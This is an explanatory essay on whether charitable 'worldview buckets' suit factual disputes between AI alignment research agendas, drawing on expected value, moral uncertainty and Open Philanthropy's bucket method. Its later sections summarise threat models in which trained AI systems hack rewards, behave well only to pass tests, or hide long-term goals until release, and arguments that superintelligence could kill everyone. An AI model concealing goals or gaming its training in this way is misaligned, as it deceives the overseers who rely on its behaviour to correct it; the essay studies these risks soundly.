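# Whether worldview buckets suit the factual disagreements between AI alignment agendas

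## Background: alignment agendas, expected value and divided budgets

A worldview bucket is a share of a charitable budget that a funder spends by the standards of one worldview, without comparing each grant against what the rest of the money could buy. Some large funders divide their budgets this way because they doubt that any single scale can rank, say, a malaria charity against a campaign to get hens out of cages. These funders also support work on the risks of advanced AI, and researchers in that field disagree about which lines of work deserve the money. They seem to disagree mainly about facts, namely how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend and where the difficulty lies. Whether buckets suit this kind of disagreement depends on what the researchers disagree about and on how a funder should compare options under uncertainty.

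### AI alignment and its research agendas

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 urged people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Definitions vary, but a common one, given by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all match what its creators or operators intended. They add that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most current research aims only to align behaviour.

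A capable AI system can still be misaligned. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attribute most alignment failures to reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its developers trained it on but badly by the standard they had in mind. An everyday case is a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions because users approve of that. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Agents that had learned to play the video game CoinRun, for example, often kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is about systems that are more capable than the people checking them. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares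 those people to chess novices, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots theirs.

An alignment agenda is a research programme for making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the assumptions behind it about what makes that difficult. These assumptions define an agenda as much as its techniques do. Two teams might run the same experiment on how models respond to human feedback and still belong to different agendas, because one expects feedback to work on far more capable systems and the other wants to find the point where it stops working.

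Some researchers try to improve today's training and oversight methods step by step. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, on an AI system's feedback based on written principles. Researchers on this agenda look for failures in such methods, fix them, and work on scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise work they cannot easily check unaided.

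Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's internal workings, so that people don't have to judge it by its answers alone. Anthropic described the goal as reverse engineering a neural network into algorithms that a person can understand. An auditor might then review a model roughly as a programmer reviews code. The method would be most valuable against a model that behaves well only to pass its tests, since its answers would look fine.

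Researchers who work on theoretical foundations want to establish, usually mathematically, what alignment requires and under which conditions a method would achieve it. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat alignment as a learning theory problem in *Alignment via Generalization*. They ask whether a system that meets the requirements its developers used in training will also meet requirements it has never encountered. People who think these foundations are necessary and missing often call for a halt to the development of more capable systems until they exist, although a researcher can work on the theory without wanting a halt.

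Each of these agendas is useful under different circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic sketched a spectrum of scenarios, from an optimistic end, where existing techniques are largely sufficient, to a pessimistic end, where nobody can control a system broadly more capable than its makers. For the easier part of the middle, the company expected a lot of progress from iterating on techniques like Constitutional AI. For the harder part, interpretability seemed to it the most promising approach. Close to the pessimistic end, it thought it might be right to concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. A difficulty hypothesis is a claim about where on such a spectrum the world lies, or about where the difficulty comes from. An agenda's usefulness depends on which of these hypotheses are true. The spectrum is one company's view and is more than three years old, and supporters of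 a given agenda might not accept where it places them.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by the person's credence in each state. For option A, this is Σ p(s) × v(A, s), where s runs over the possible states, p(s) is the credence in state s, and v(A, s) is the value of A's outcome in that state.

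Suppose a village can afford one new well. A well at the northern site would supply 400 households, but only if the aquifer reaches that far, and the village engineer's credence that it does is 0.3. A well at the southern site would supply 100 households, and her credence that there is water there is 0.9.

- North: 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 0 = 120 households
- South: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 households

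She digs in the north. Her deputy has read the same geological survey but puts the chance of water in the north at 0.2. He therefore values the northern well at 80 households and would dig in the south. They want the same thing and count it in the same unit, so they have a common scale. They disagree only about the chance of water in the north, which a test bore might settle. If the southern figures are held fixed, anyone whose credence in the northern aquifer exceeds 0.225 should prefer the north, and anyone with a lower credence should prefer the south.

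The rule is indifferent to risk, so it treats a 30 per cent chance of supplying 400 households as exactly as good as supplying 120 for certain. Many people would refuse such a gamble with their own savings. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, argued that a philanthropist has less reason to refuse, because failing to do any good carries no special penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

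### Empirical, moral and methodological uncertainty

The engineer and her deputy were unsure only about a fact, but funders are often unsure about more. Karnofsky distinguished empirical uncertainty (about facts), moral uncertainty (about what is valuable; he calls this "normative" uncertainty) and methodological uncertainty (about how to reason under uncertainty). A single grant can involve all three, as his example of caged hens does.

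In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation estimated that campaigns aimed at corporations spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. Doubt about that figure is empirical, and better records of what the corporations did would reduce it. How much a hen's suffering counts compared with a human's is a moral question, and two people who agree on how many hens were spared could still disagree widely about it.

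Including moral doubt in an expected value calculation raises a methodological doubt. Open Philanthropy illustrated the calculation in 2018. Suppose there is a 50 per cent probability that a chicken counts 1 per cent as much as a human, and a 50 per cent probability that it counts for nothing. The chicken's expected weight is then 0.5 per cent, so helping 300,000 chickens counts as much as helping 1,500 people. Other things being equal, that grant beats one that helps 1,000 people. But one may reasonably wonder whether to move money on the basis of a weight that rests so largely on ignorance, or to distrust this way of deciding. Another expected value calculation cannot settle the question, because it would assume that the method is sound.

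Evidence helps more with some of these doubts than with others. Coefficient Giving, as the same funder is now called, describes its approach in *Worldview Diversification*, which holds that more information alone cannot resolve disagreements about values, since thoughtful people with the same evidence can differ on which kinds of good matter most. Methodological disputes pose a different problem, because the parties may disagree about what the evidence allows them to conclude.

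### Worldview buckets

Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and he noted that these sets mix facts, values and methods in ways that are sometimes very hard to disentangle. In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital among buckets, with one maximising impact from a long-term perspective, another from a near-term perspective, and so on. Each bucket would have its own causes and its own bar for grants. In the simplest version, which the funder called blunt and unprincipled but useful as a starting point, human-centred and animal-inclusive giving each receive half. Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It divides money among them mainly because it sees no obvious shared scale for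 their results. A funder who ranks every project by one measure, and spreads money only because each project can absorb a limited amount, is diversifying without buckets. Alignment research would most naturally fall under global catastrophic risk, so giving each agenda its own bucket would mean splitting a single existing bucket.

### The argument against buckets for alignment agendas

In 2018 Open Philanthropy left open how far to treat worldviews as agents with fundamentally different goals, who might make deals with one another, and how far to treat them as empirical beliefs, to which a funder can assign probabilities and apply the expected value rule. Karnofsky had drawn a similar distinction in 2016 between differences of opinion, where perfect information would show that one side was right, and differences in fundamental values, which might persist however much people learned. Alignment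 agendas seem to differ in opinion rather than in fundamental values.

1. A funder needs separate buckets only where the options have no common scale.
2. Supporters of rival alignment agendas share a goal, namely advanced AI systems that do what people intend and cause no catastrophe.
3. Their disagreement is about facts, chiefly how hard alignment is and where the difficulty lies.
4. Where people share a goal and disagree only about facts, a funder can measure every option by its contribution to that goal and weight the results by credences in the disputed facts.

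Conclusion: a funder can compare alignment agendas on one scale, and they need no separate buckets.

This is the same reasoning that worked for the village well, with hypotheses about how difficult alignment is in place of hypotheses about the aquifer. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the four premises, and there are grounds for questioning each of them.

Buckets may be useful even where a common scale exists. Coefficient Giving lists some benefits of working across several worldviews that would remain even with a common scale, such as keeping capacity in several fields in case its beliefs change, and applying lessons from one field to another. A critic of the argument could claim the same benefits for working across several alignment agendas, but would still have to explain why ordinary diversification could not provide them.

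Alignment agendas may also differ in their goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish ideals that are all called alignment: that systems reliably carry out the tasks people give them, that their use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that they do not pursue undesirable aims of their own and escape human control. Work towards one ideal can set back another. For instance, training a model to make fewer false statements may reduce misinformation, but somebody who fears an AI takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Aligning AI with "what people intend" also requires choosing between intentions, because people want different things from AI systems.

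Jha and colleagues partly support the claim that the disagreement is factual. They point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give the danger low priority must find it implausible, which is a difference of belief. But they also describe a dispute over method, in which some researchers accept speculation about future systems as unavoidable and others regard it as a distraction from concrete harms. A similar dispute may divide the agendas sketched above. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its primary source of ground truth was empirical evidence from training and evaluating models, and it doubted how far anyone could get "from the armchair alone". A researcher who thinks present systems reveal little about much more capable ones would give that evidence less weight. One can describe this as a disagreement about fact (how well lessons from current systems carry over) or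 about method (how to reason when the relevant systems do not yet exist).

The last premise requires credences that a funder can use, and supporters of different agendas will offer different ones. In the village, a test bore could show whether the engineer or her deputy was right. There may be no equivalent test for alignment in time, since Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The evidence also does not always support a single number. Suppose the deputy could say only that the chance of water in the north was between 0.1 and 0.4. The northern well's expected value would then be anywhere from 40 to 160 households, against 90 for the southern well, so the comparison would not settle where to dig.

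## How the bucket method works and what it was built for

### From worldviews to budgets

Karnofsky set out the bucket method most fully in a 2018 post for Open Philanthropy. The plan was tentative, and he expected the details to take years to work out, but its steps have a clear order.

A funder begins with the choices between worldviews that would move the most money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had two: whether to count animals or only people, and whether to judge grants by their effect on the long-term future or by the good they do within roughly 50 years. These choices give four possible worldviews, but it expected to work mainly with three. People focused on the long-term future would favour much the same grants whether or not they counted animals, so a single metric (the odds of civilisation reaching an enlightened and robust state) seemed to serve both groups well. Even a moral disagreement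 did not justify separate buckets if one metric suited both sides.

The funder must then decide how much weight to give each worldview. One option was to fund each in proportion to the probability that the funder would endorse it after long reflection. But worldviews also differ in how much they imply is at stake. Suppose a funder's credence is 80 per cent in worldview A and 20 per cent in worldview B, and that B's best grants, if B is correct, do 1,000 times as much good as A's best grants do if A is correct. Proportional funding gives B a fifth of the money. The expected value rule puts B's grants far ahead, since 0.2 × 1,000 is 200 and 0.8 × 1 is only 0.8. Open Philanthropy expected to choose an allocation between these two. It was also unsure how far figures like "1,000 times" make sense, because they compare good done under one worldview with good done under another.

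To turn the weights into budgets, interested staff members would each write down their preferred split and discuss their differences, and the people behind Good Ventures, the foundation whose money was being allocated, would decide. In 2018, the likely result was at least half of the capital for long-term work and about a tenth for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic reasoning. Open Philanthropy also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and policy, largely to attract good people and build experience.

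Staff then judge the grants in each bucket by that bucket's own metric. They compare a long-term grant with the weakest long-term grant they would otherwise make, and don't ask whether the money would do more good in a malaria programme. To work this way, Open Philanthropy gave up the single benchmark it had used to decide whether to make a grant or save the money.

Fixed shares may leave a worldview short of money when it has unusually good uses for it, so Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as people who can make deals. Representatives of the long-term and near-term worldviews might agree that the long-term bucket grows if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years turns out to exceed some threshold, and that the near-term bucket grows if the risk is below a second, lower threshold. He thought some pair of thresholds would leave both sides better off in expectation.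 He also considered honouring deals that the two sides would have made before anyone knew how large the risks were. In such deals, a fact about the world determines where the money goes, but the parties still want different things.

### Why one metric would not do

Judging near-term grants by a single metric tends to direct all the money to one place. In 2016 Karnofsky compared campaigns to free hens from cages with the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell thought could save a year of human life for about $100. If a dollar spares 200 hens and each gains two years that are 25 per cent better, the campaigns provide the equivalent of 100 hen-years per dollar, at one cent each. If a hen's year counts as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts for a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if it counts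 for nothing, they do none. The two options are equally cost-effective only if a hen-year is worth about one ten-thousandth of a human year, and it would be a coincidence if that were the right weight.

In 2018 Karnofsky gave four reasons for not simply following the metric: concentration risks, outlier opportunities, practical incommensurability and philosophical incommensurability.

If Open Philanthropy concentrated its giving, its reputation and its hope of advising many other donors would depend on a few small fields. Very few people work on highly cost-effective ways of helping animals, for instance. If the metric favoured the long-term future, most of the funder's impact would be unobservable or would matter only in very unlikely events, so staff could learn little from their results. These drawbacks don't depend on whether worldviews share a scale, and a funder with a single scale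 could try to count them on it.

The case for outlier opportunities rests on an example in which a funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns, which improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and the best global health charities, which improve one human year for every $500. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5 per cent of a human year, a dollar spent on chickens is worth five human years, or 2,500 times as much as a dollar spent on people. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million human years for $1 million. At two human years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times better than the usual grant for people but only 40 per cent as good as the campaigns. A funder using a single metric would turn it down, but Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it.

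This intuition depends on doubting the 0.5 per cent figure. If the village engineer found a southern site 1,000 times better than the usual southern site but still worse than the northern one, nobody would think she owed the south a well. Open Philanthropy accepted that some version of the outlier principle may follow from incommensurability, although it thought the intuition worth noting separately.

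Practical incommensurability means that the two sides have no usable method of comparison that both could accept as fair. An expected value calculation doesn't qualify if one side distrusts such calculations, as some people do when they involve moral weights for animals. Open Philanthropy saw the same difficulty in the dispute about the long-term future, where the expected value calculation consists largely of speculative forecasts, which one side distrusts.

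Philosophical incommensurability means that no correct exchange rate exists between two worldviews' units of value. It is more fundamental because it would remain even if everyone trusted the calculation. Karnofsky illustrated it by comparing chickens and humans in two ways.

### One set of credences, two units

Return to the choice between helping 300,000 chickens and helping 1,000 people. As before, the funder has a credence of 50 per cent in an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts for 1 per cent as much as a human. On the human-centric view, which gets the other 50 per cent, a chicken counts for almost nothing, say one millionth. (Karnofsky used zero, but a millionth makes it possible to run the calculation in both directions.)

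| Fixed unit | Animal-inclusive view (50%) | Human-centric view (50%) | Expected value | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | chicken = 0.01 | chicken = 0.000001 | chicken ≈ 0.005 | Chickens: worth 1,500 humans, against 1,000 |
| Chicken = 1 | human = 100 | human = 1,000,000 | human = 500,050 | Humans: worth 500 million chickens, against 300,000 |

The funder's credences and each view's exchange rate between chickens and humans are the same in both rows. But the funder should help the chickens if the unit is the human, and should help the people, by a margin of more than 1,600 to 1, if the unit is the chicken.

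The reversal comes from the choice of scale for each view's values. Suppose that on view i a human has value hᵢ and a chicken has value cᵢ. The view determines only the ratio of the two, so multiplying both by any positive number kᵢ leaves its ranking of grants unchanged. But the expected value rule adds values across views. It compares 300,000 × Σ pᵢcᵢ with 1,000 × Σ pᵢhᵢ, where a larger kᵢ has the same effect as a larger credence pᵢ.

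Switching the unit from the human to the chicken multiplies every value on the animal-inclusive view by 100 and every value on the human-centric view by a million. This makes the relative weight of the human-centric view 10,000 times larger. The funder would get the same answer by keeping the human as the unit and cutting its credence in the animal-inclusive view from one half to about one in 10,000.

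*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which concerns AI agents that act on several moral theories at once, gives a simpler example. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", adding up the raw numbers gives far too much weight to the theory with the smaller unit. One could convert micro-utils to utils, but there is no agreed way to convert between moral theories.

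This problem doesn't arise with the village well, because a household with water is the same outcome whether or not the aquifer reaches the northern site. The engineer could count people or litres instead of households. As long as she used the same conversion in every state of the world, all her totals would change by the same factor and the same site would still be better. Changing the unit from humans to chickens, by contrast, uses a different conversion factor for each moral view.

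Even if we knew everything a caged hen feels, we would still not know how to put two moralities on one scale. Facts would help if the only doubt were whether chickens are conscious in a morally relevant way, and Karnofsky wrote in a footnote to the 2018 post that the ordinary single-metric approach would be appropriate in that case. So even in the bucket method's leading example, he did not think a purely factual uncertainty called for buckets.

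Philosophers and animal welfare researchers call this the moral two envelopes problem. The name comes from an older puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a faulty calculation makes swapping seem better whichever envelope a person holds. Derek Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* (2024) discusses the problem in connection with a project to estimate different species' capacities for welfare. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), Michael St. Jules argues for fixing the value of human welfare, because people understand what welfare is worth from their own experience and are uncertain how animals compare. Karnofsky also found it more intuitive to fix the human value, which implies that more is at stake in the world if animals count. That implication seemed right to him, but he had no clear principle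 for preferring this approach.

### Comparing moral theories after all

Some philosophers think a principle is available, at least for many moral disputes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons that the theory implies for choosing it. The rule is to average this strength across theories, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest result:

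EC(A) = Σ p(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here p(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is option A's choiceworthiness on that theory. The formula is the ordinary expected value rule with moral theories in place of states of the world. If a funder can use this formula, the funder can put moral disagreements on one scale too, which weakens the case for buckets even where they seemed most suitable.

One argument from MacAskill and colleagues concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether this doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. MacAskill and colleagues find it implausible that her decision should depend on which kind of doubt it is. If it did, she might have to put a lot of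 effort into classifying her uncertainty before she could decide.

Karnofsky's footnote gives a funder a reason to treat factual and moral doubt about chickens differently, since factual doubt would lead to one metric and moral doubt might lead to buckets. Sophie's case is easier than the funder's in one respect, because she already knows how wrong it would be to eat a person, and this gives her a scale whether her doubt is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues apply their rule directly only where theories can be compared. Sophie's case therefore shows that a common scale is sometimes available under moral doubt, but some moral doubts may still rule one out.

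The harder dispute is whether a scale exists in other cases. Sceptics point out that a theory's unit is arbitrary, since rescaling its numbers (as with kᵢ above) changes none of its rankings. They conclude that it is meaningless to call a gain on one theory larger than a gain on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would rule out even comparisons that seem obvious.

Their example is close to Karnofsky's. On one theory only human welfare counts, and on another the welfare of all sentient creatures counts, with an animal worth half a human. If the value of a human is the same on both theories, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the broader one. Someone who wants to give the theories equal influence might instead rescale both to run from 0 to 100, but then the 100 humans would be worth only 20 on the broader theory. A person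 who comes to care about animals doesn't usually conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she thought. The theories differ only about animals, so it is natural to keep the value of a human fixed.

For the two grants, this favours using the human as the unit, and therefore the grant for chickens. It also provides part of the principle that Karnofsky lacked, but it does not settle every case. In another of their examples, Thomas initially believes that human welfare matters ten times as much as animal welfare because humans are rational, and later decides that the two matter equally. He may have stopped believing that rationality adds value, in which case humans matter less than he thought. Or he may have come to see animals as rational in the relevant sense, in which case animals matter more. His ranking of humans and animals is the same either way, but more is at stake if he has come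 to see animals as rational.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading credence over such versions of a theory, and so averaging over uncertainty about the scale too. The answer can then depend on very small credences. In the example of the two grants, suppose the funder mostly fixes the human but has a 1 per cent credence, within the human-centric view, that a human matters 10,000 times as much as on the animal-inclusive view (which is what fixing the chicken implies). The grant for people then wins by more than 30 to 1. But if the funder describes the same doubt as a 1 per cent credence that everything on the animal-inclusive view matters 10,000 times less, the grant for chickens wins by about 3 to 2.

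The two-units problem therefore recurs at a higher level. Averaging over scales avoids it only if there is a further scale on which each version has a definite place. MacAskill and colleagues argue that there is one, by analogy with rival physical theories, which can assign different masses to the same object even though both are theories of mass. A funder who accepts the analogy can use their rule coherently, but would still need to find usable credences about where each version belongs on the scale.

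In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney also defends comparisons that draw on the content of theories. He thinks that if one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, a person should assume, other things being equal, that beauty matters equally on both. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes the person ought to have some belief about how the theories compare, which a sceptic denies. So even people who think such comparisons are often possible disagree about what makes them correct.

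Some also object to the rule itself, because a theory on which an enormous amount is at stake can dominate a decision even if the person thinks it almost certainly false. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats this as a reason to reject the rule and proposes alternatives that combine moral theories as one might combine the welfare of a society's members. MacAskill and colleagues agree that tiny probabilities of vast stakes are worrying, but they regard this as a general problem in decision theory that arises for factual uncertainty too. Before the first atomic test, for example, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be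 less bad. If MacAskill and colleagues are right, protection against fanaticism is not a reason to use buckets only for moral disputes.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories may not be comparable, since someone could reasonably hold, for instance, that pleasure and artistic achievement are incomparable. For such cases they propose other procedures, such as variance voting, which rescales theories so that their values are equally spread out before adding them up. A funder could therefore accept incommensurability and still rank all its grants in a single list. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* adopts MacAskill's earlier suggestion of first merging all comparable theories by the expected value rule and using a special procedure only for what remains. Open Philanthropy's decision to merge the two long-term worldviews followed much the same pattern.

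Coefficient Giving rejects the idea that a common currency, such as the value of saving a human life today, could reconcile its worldviews. Others may think that someone who treats human and animal suffering as equal is missing what is distinctively bad about human suffering. Coefficient Giving sees this as a disagreement about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. This is a fair challenge to the method of holding human value fixed, since two people can value a human life for such different reasons that it is unclear whether they agree about it. But Coefficient Giving calls its own position controversial, and it accepts that dividing money in this way fails to maximise impact by any single standard. That is acceptable if no single standard is right. Where both sides already accept a standard, however, dividing the money does less good by that standard, and the argument from incommensurability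 does not justify the loss.

### What kind of disagreement the method was for

Funders did not build buckets only for disagreements about values. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of a worldview included uncertainty about facts and methods, and several buckets depended on such uncertainty. Part of the case for the near-term worldview was the poor reputation of long-range speculation, and Open Philanthropy had begun to examine the factual question of whether the track record of such speculation was as bad as people believed. The organisation also considered whether to count a purely methodological choice as a choice between worldviews. One method follows a single chain of reasoning to its conclusion, and the other gives limited weight to each of many separate perspectives. Open Philanthropy left this choice off its main list, but did not rule it out for involving no values.

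The worldviews in use today are just as mixed. Coefficient Giving says they differ in their theories of change, the evidence behind them and the expected timing of results, as well as in moral priorities. Supporters of its global health and scientific progress worldviews could both want people to live longer and better lives, so a clash of fundamental values between them is hard to find. They may put different weight on future people, but much of their disagreement seems to be about whether measurable help for the poor or faster discovery achieves more, and a funder could try to assign probabilities to each answer.

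The philosophical defence of buckets is narrower than this practice. Karnofsky's main ethical argument in 2016 used a "veil of ignorance". He imagined people with incommensurable values negotiating before any of them knew how much money they would have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will put some money into the causes that matter most to the others. Karnofsky guessed that, in causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money might achieve only about twice as much. On that guess, a rich party who honours the agreement loses at most half of what it could have achieved by its own standards, and everyone gains a great deal if someone else turns out to be rich. Karnofsky explicitly supposed that the worldviews represent different fundamental values, "not just different opinions".

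It works much less well for people who share a goal. Behind the same veil, the engineer and her deputy would have little reason to promise each other half the drilling budget. Both want households to have water, so they would agree to test the ground and dig wherever the results pointed. They might reconsider if they expected to keep disagreeing after every available test. The deputy would then expect, by his own credences, that the engineer would waste the money, and he might want a guaranteed share as insurance. But a funder that has settled on its own credences about the aquifer has nobody to insure, so it can dig where it expects to supply the most households.

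The 2018 post left open whether to model worldviews as agents or as factual beliefs. It leaned towards agents where the problem was incommensurability and, in the footnote about animal consciousness, towards beliefs for purely factual questions. Coefficient Giving now finds the "most compelling case" for diversification in moral philosophy. Together, these statements support separate buckets where people disagree about values or method. They allow for factual disagreement inside buckets because it is so hard to separate from disagreement about values and method. In none of them is a factual disagreement enough on its own to make options incommensurable.

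Karnofsky's contrast between values and opinions implies a test, which is whether perfect information would settle the disagreement. It would settle the disagreement about the well, since anyone who knew where the water was would know where to dig. It might not settle the one about hens, because two people who knew everything about the hens could still weigh their suffering differently.

In this test, "information" has to mean ordinary facts about the world. MacAskill and colleagues treat moral theories as claims that can be true or false, so a person who knew everything would also know which theory was true, and no disagreement would remain. Karnofsky mentioned perfect information and perfect insight into one's own values as two separate things a funder lacks.

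Disputes about method are harder to classify. If two people disagree about whether to trust forecasts of the distant future, seeing the future would end their argument, so their dispute counts as factual under the test. Yet Open Philanthropy treated this dispute as a reason for buckets, because a funder has to spend money before anyone knows the outcome. Karnofsky also thought that better reasoning about the information his organisation already had might show some worldviews to be mistaken. The test is therefore good at finding disagreements about values, but when perfect information would resolve a disagreement, a funder may still be unable to compare its sides fairly on one scale today.

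Incommensurable values can justify putting alignment agendas in separate buckets only if the agendas' supporters would still want the money to go to different places even if they all knew how hard alignment is and which methods would work. Otherwise, the case for buckets would have to rest on a dispute about how to reason from current evidence, or on practical benefits that ordinary diversification could not provide.

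## What rival alignment agendas disagree about

What divides supporters of rival agendas determines whether they would still disagree if they knew all the facts, so it helps to state the disputed claims precisely enough that each could be true or false.

### Three scenarios and the work each favours

Anthropic divided its spectrum of difficulty into three groups of scenarios. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption from automation or shifts in international power. Anthropic thought it might shift towards helping policymakers with these dangers. In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference here. In the pessimistic scenarios, no method can control a system more capable than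 people, so research can only provide evidence that the methods fail, in order to get the world's institutions to stop anyone from building such systems.

The scenarios also favour different kinds of technical research. Anthropic distinguishes developing methods that make models safer from testing whether those methods succeed. If alignment is fairly tractable, the new methods may be the company's most valuable work. Testing matters more the harder alignment is, because it would find flaws in the methods or, if alignment is nearly impossible, support the case for a halt.

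Anthropic's description of the pessimistic scenarios called people's inability to control advanced AI "simply an empirical fact". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) also treats difficulty as a matter of fact. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah. On this scale, alignment might be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, flying to the moon or resolving P versus NP (a famous open problem in mathematics). Hubinger thinks it is about as hard as the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. But he finds it very possible that alignment is as hard as flying to the moon, and he sees little evidence against that so far.

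A single scale of difficulty leaves out what makes alignment difficult. Two researchers could both think alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme and still fund different projects, because one worries about deceptive systems and the other about AI output too complex for people to check.

### Five disputed propositions

Five propositions cover most of the dispute:

1. Methods that make current models behave well will also work on models far more capable than people.
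2. Training will give some capable systems long-term goals that their developers did not intend and that the systems conceal.
3. Serious failures will show early enough, and in mild enough forms, for developers to correct them.
4. People can reliably check work that they could not do themselves, with help from AI if necessary.
5. Researchers can solve the central problems of alignment in theory before the systems concerned exist.

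Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, comes close to accepting that current methods will carry over. He told the news site Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that he left his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough, partly because language models already understand human values fairly well from training on human text.

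Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the opposite. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, meaning a system better than every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current techniques. They suggest that relying on methods tested only on weaker systems is like testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and its online supplement.

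Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that current methods will not simply carry over to superintelligence. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Many methods depend on this and won't work in the same way once it stops being true. But Leike is more optimistic than ever, because he thinks current methods only have to produce a system that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. Such systems could then work out how to align their successors.

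Hubinger also supports this plan but doesn't want to rely on it. The automated researcher has to be aligned, which might require solving some of the hard problems first, and it might not have time to finish if developers are racing each other. Hubinger and Leike agree that today's methods are insufficient for superintelligence. Much of their disagreement is about how capable a system those methods must be able to align before AI can take over alignment research.

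### Hidden goals and late failures

Hubinger sets out how training could produce hidden goals. Developers have commercial reasons to train AI systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Gathering resources and influence helps with such tasks, so enough of this training may create an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. Most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training, since this would preserve their goals until developers release the agents. Training would then stop correcting those goals, because it rewards results and the results already look good.

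At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem arising by each of three routes. He gave 20–25 per cent to training on long tasks, 10–15 per cent to training that brings out a malign character from among the many a model has learned to imitate, and 5–10 per cent to learning to predict text creating a misaligned system by itself. By late 2025 he had lowered the last estimate to 1–5 per cent. He still considered training on long tasks the most worrying route, because developers had done little of it and so had not yet tested the concern.

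Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that training creates unwanted goals. In their view, training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and developers have little control over what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet led to people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can pause training, test a model and change course. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes further, arguing that today's systems are already evidence that intelligence need not involve ruthless pursuit of a goal. On this view, models start out benign, and training selects for dangerous traits too weakly to change that.

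The dispute about hidden goals affects the dispute about early warnings, because a system that conceals its goals gives fewer warnings. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times, survive and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any new model to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend. Leike likewise expects developers to adapt their safeguards gradually as models improve.

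Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. Kraus finds it unclear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems that could kill everyone, and suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump in capability. A commenter in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* denies that the argument needs a jump. The commenter argues that even if progress is gradual, at some point people can no longer survive failures and learn from them, and the methods have to work both before and after that point.

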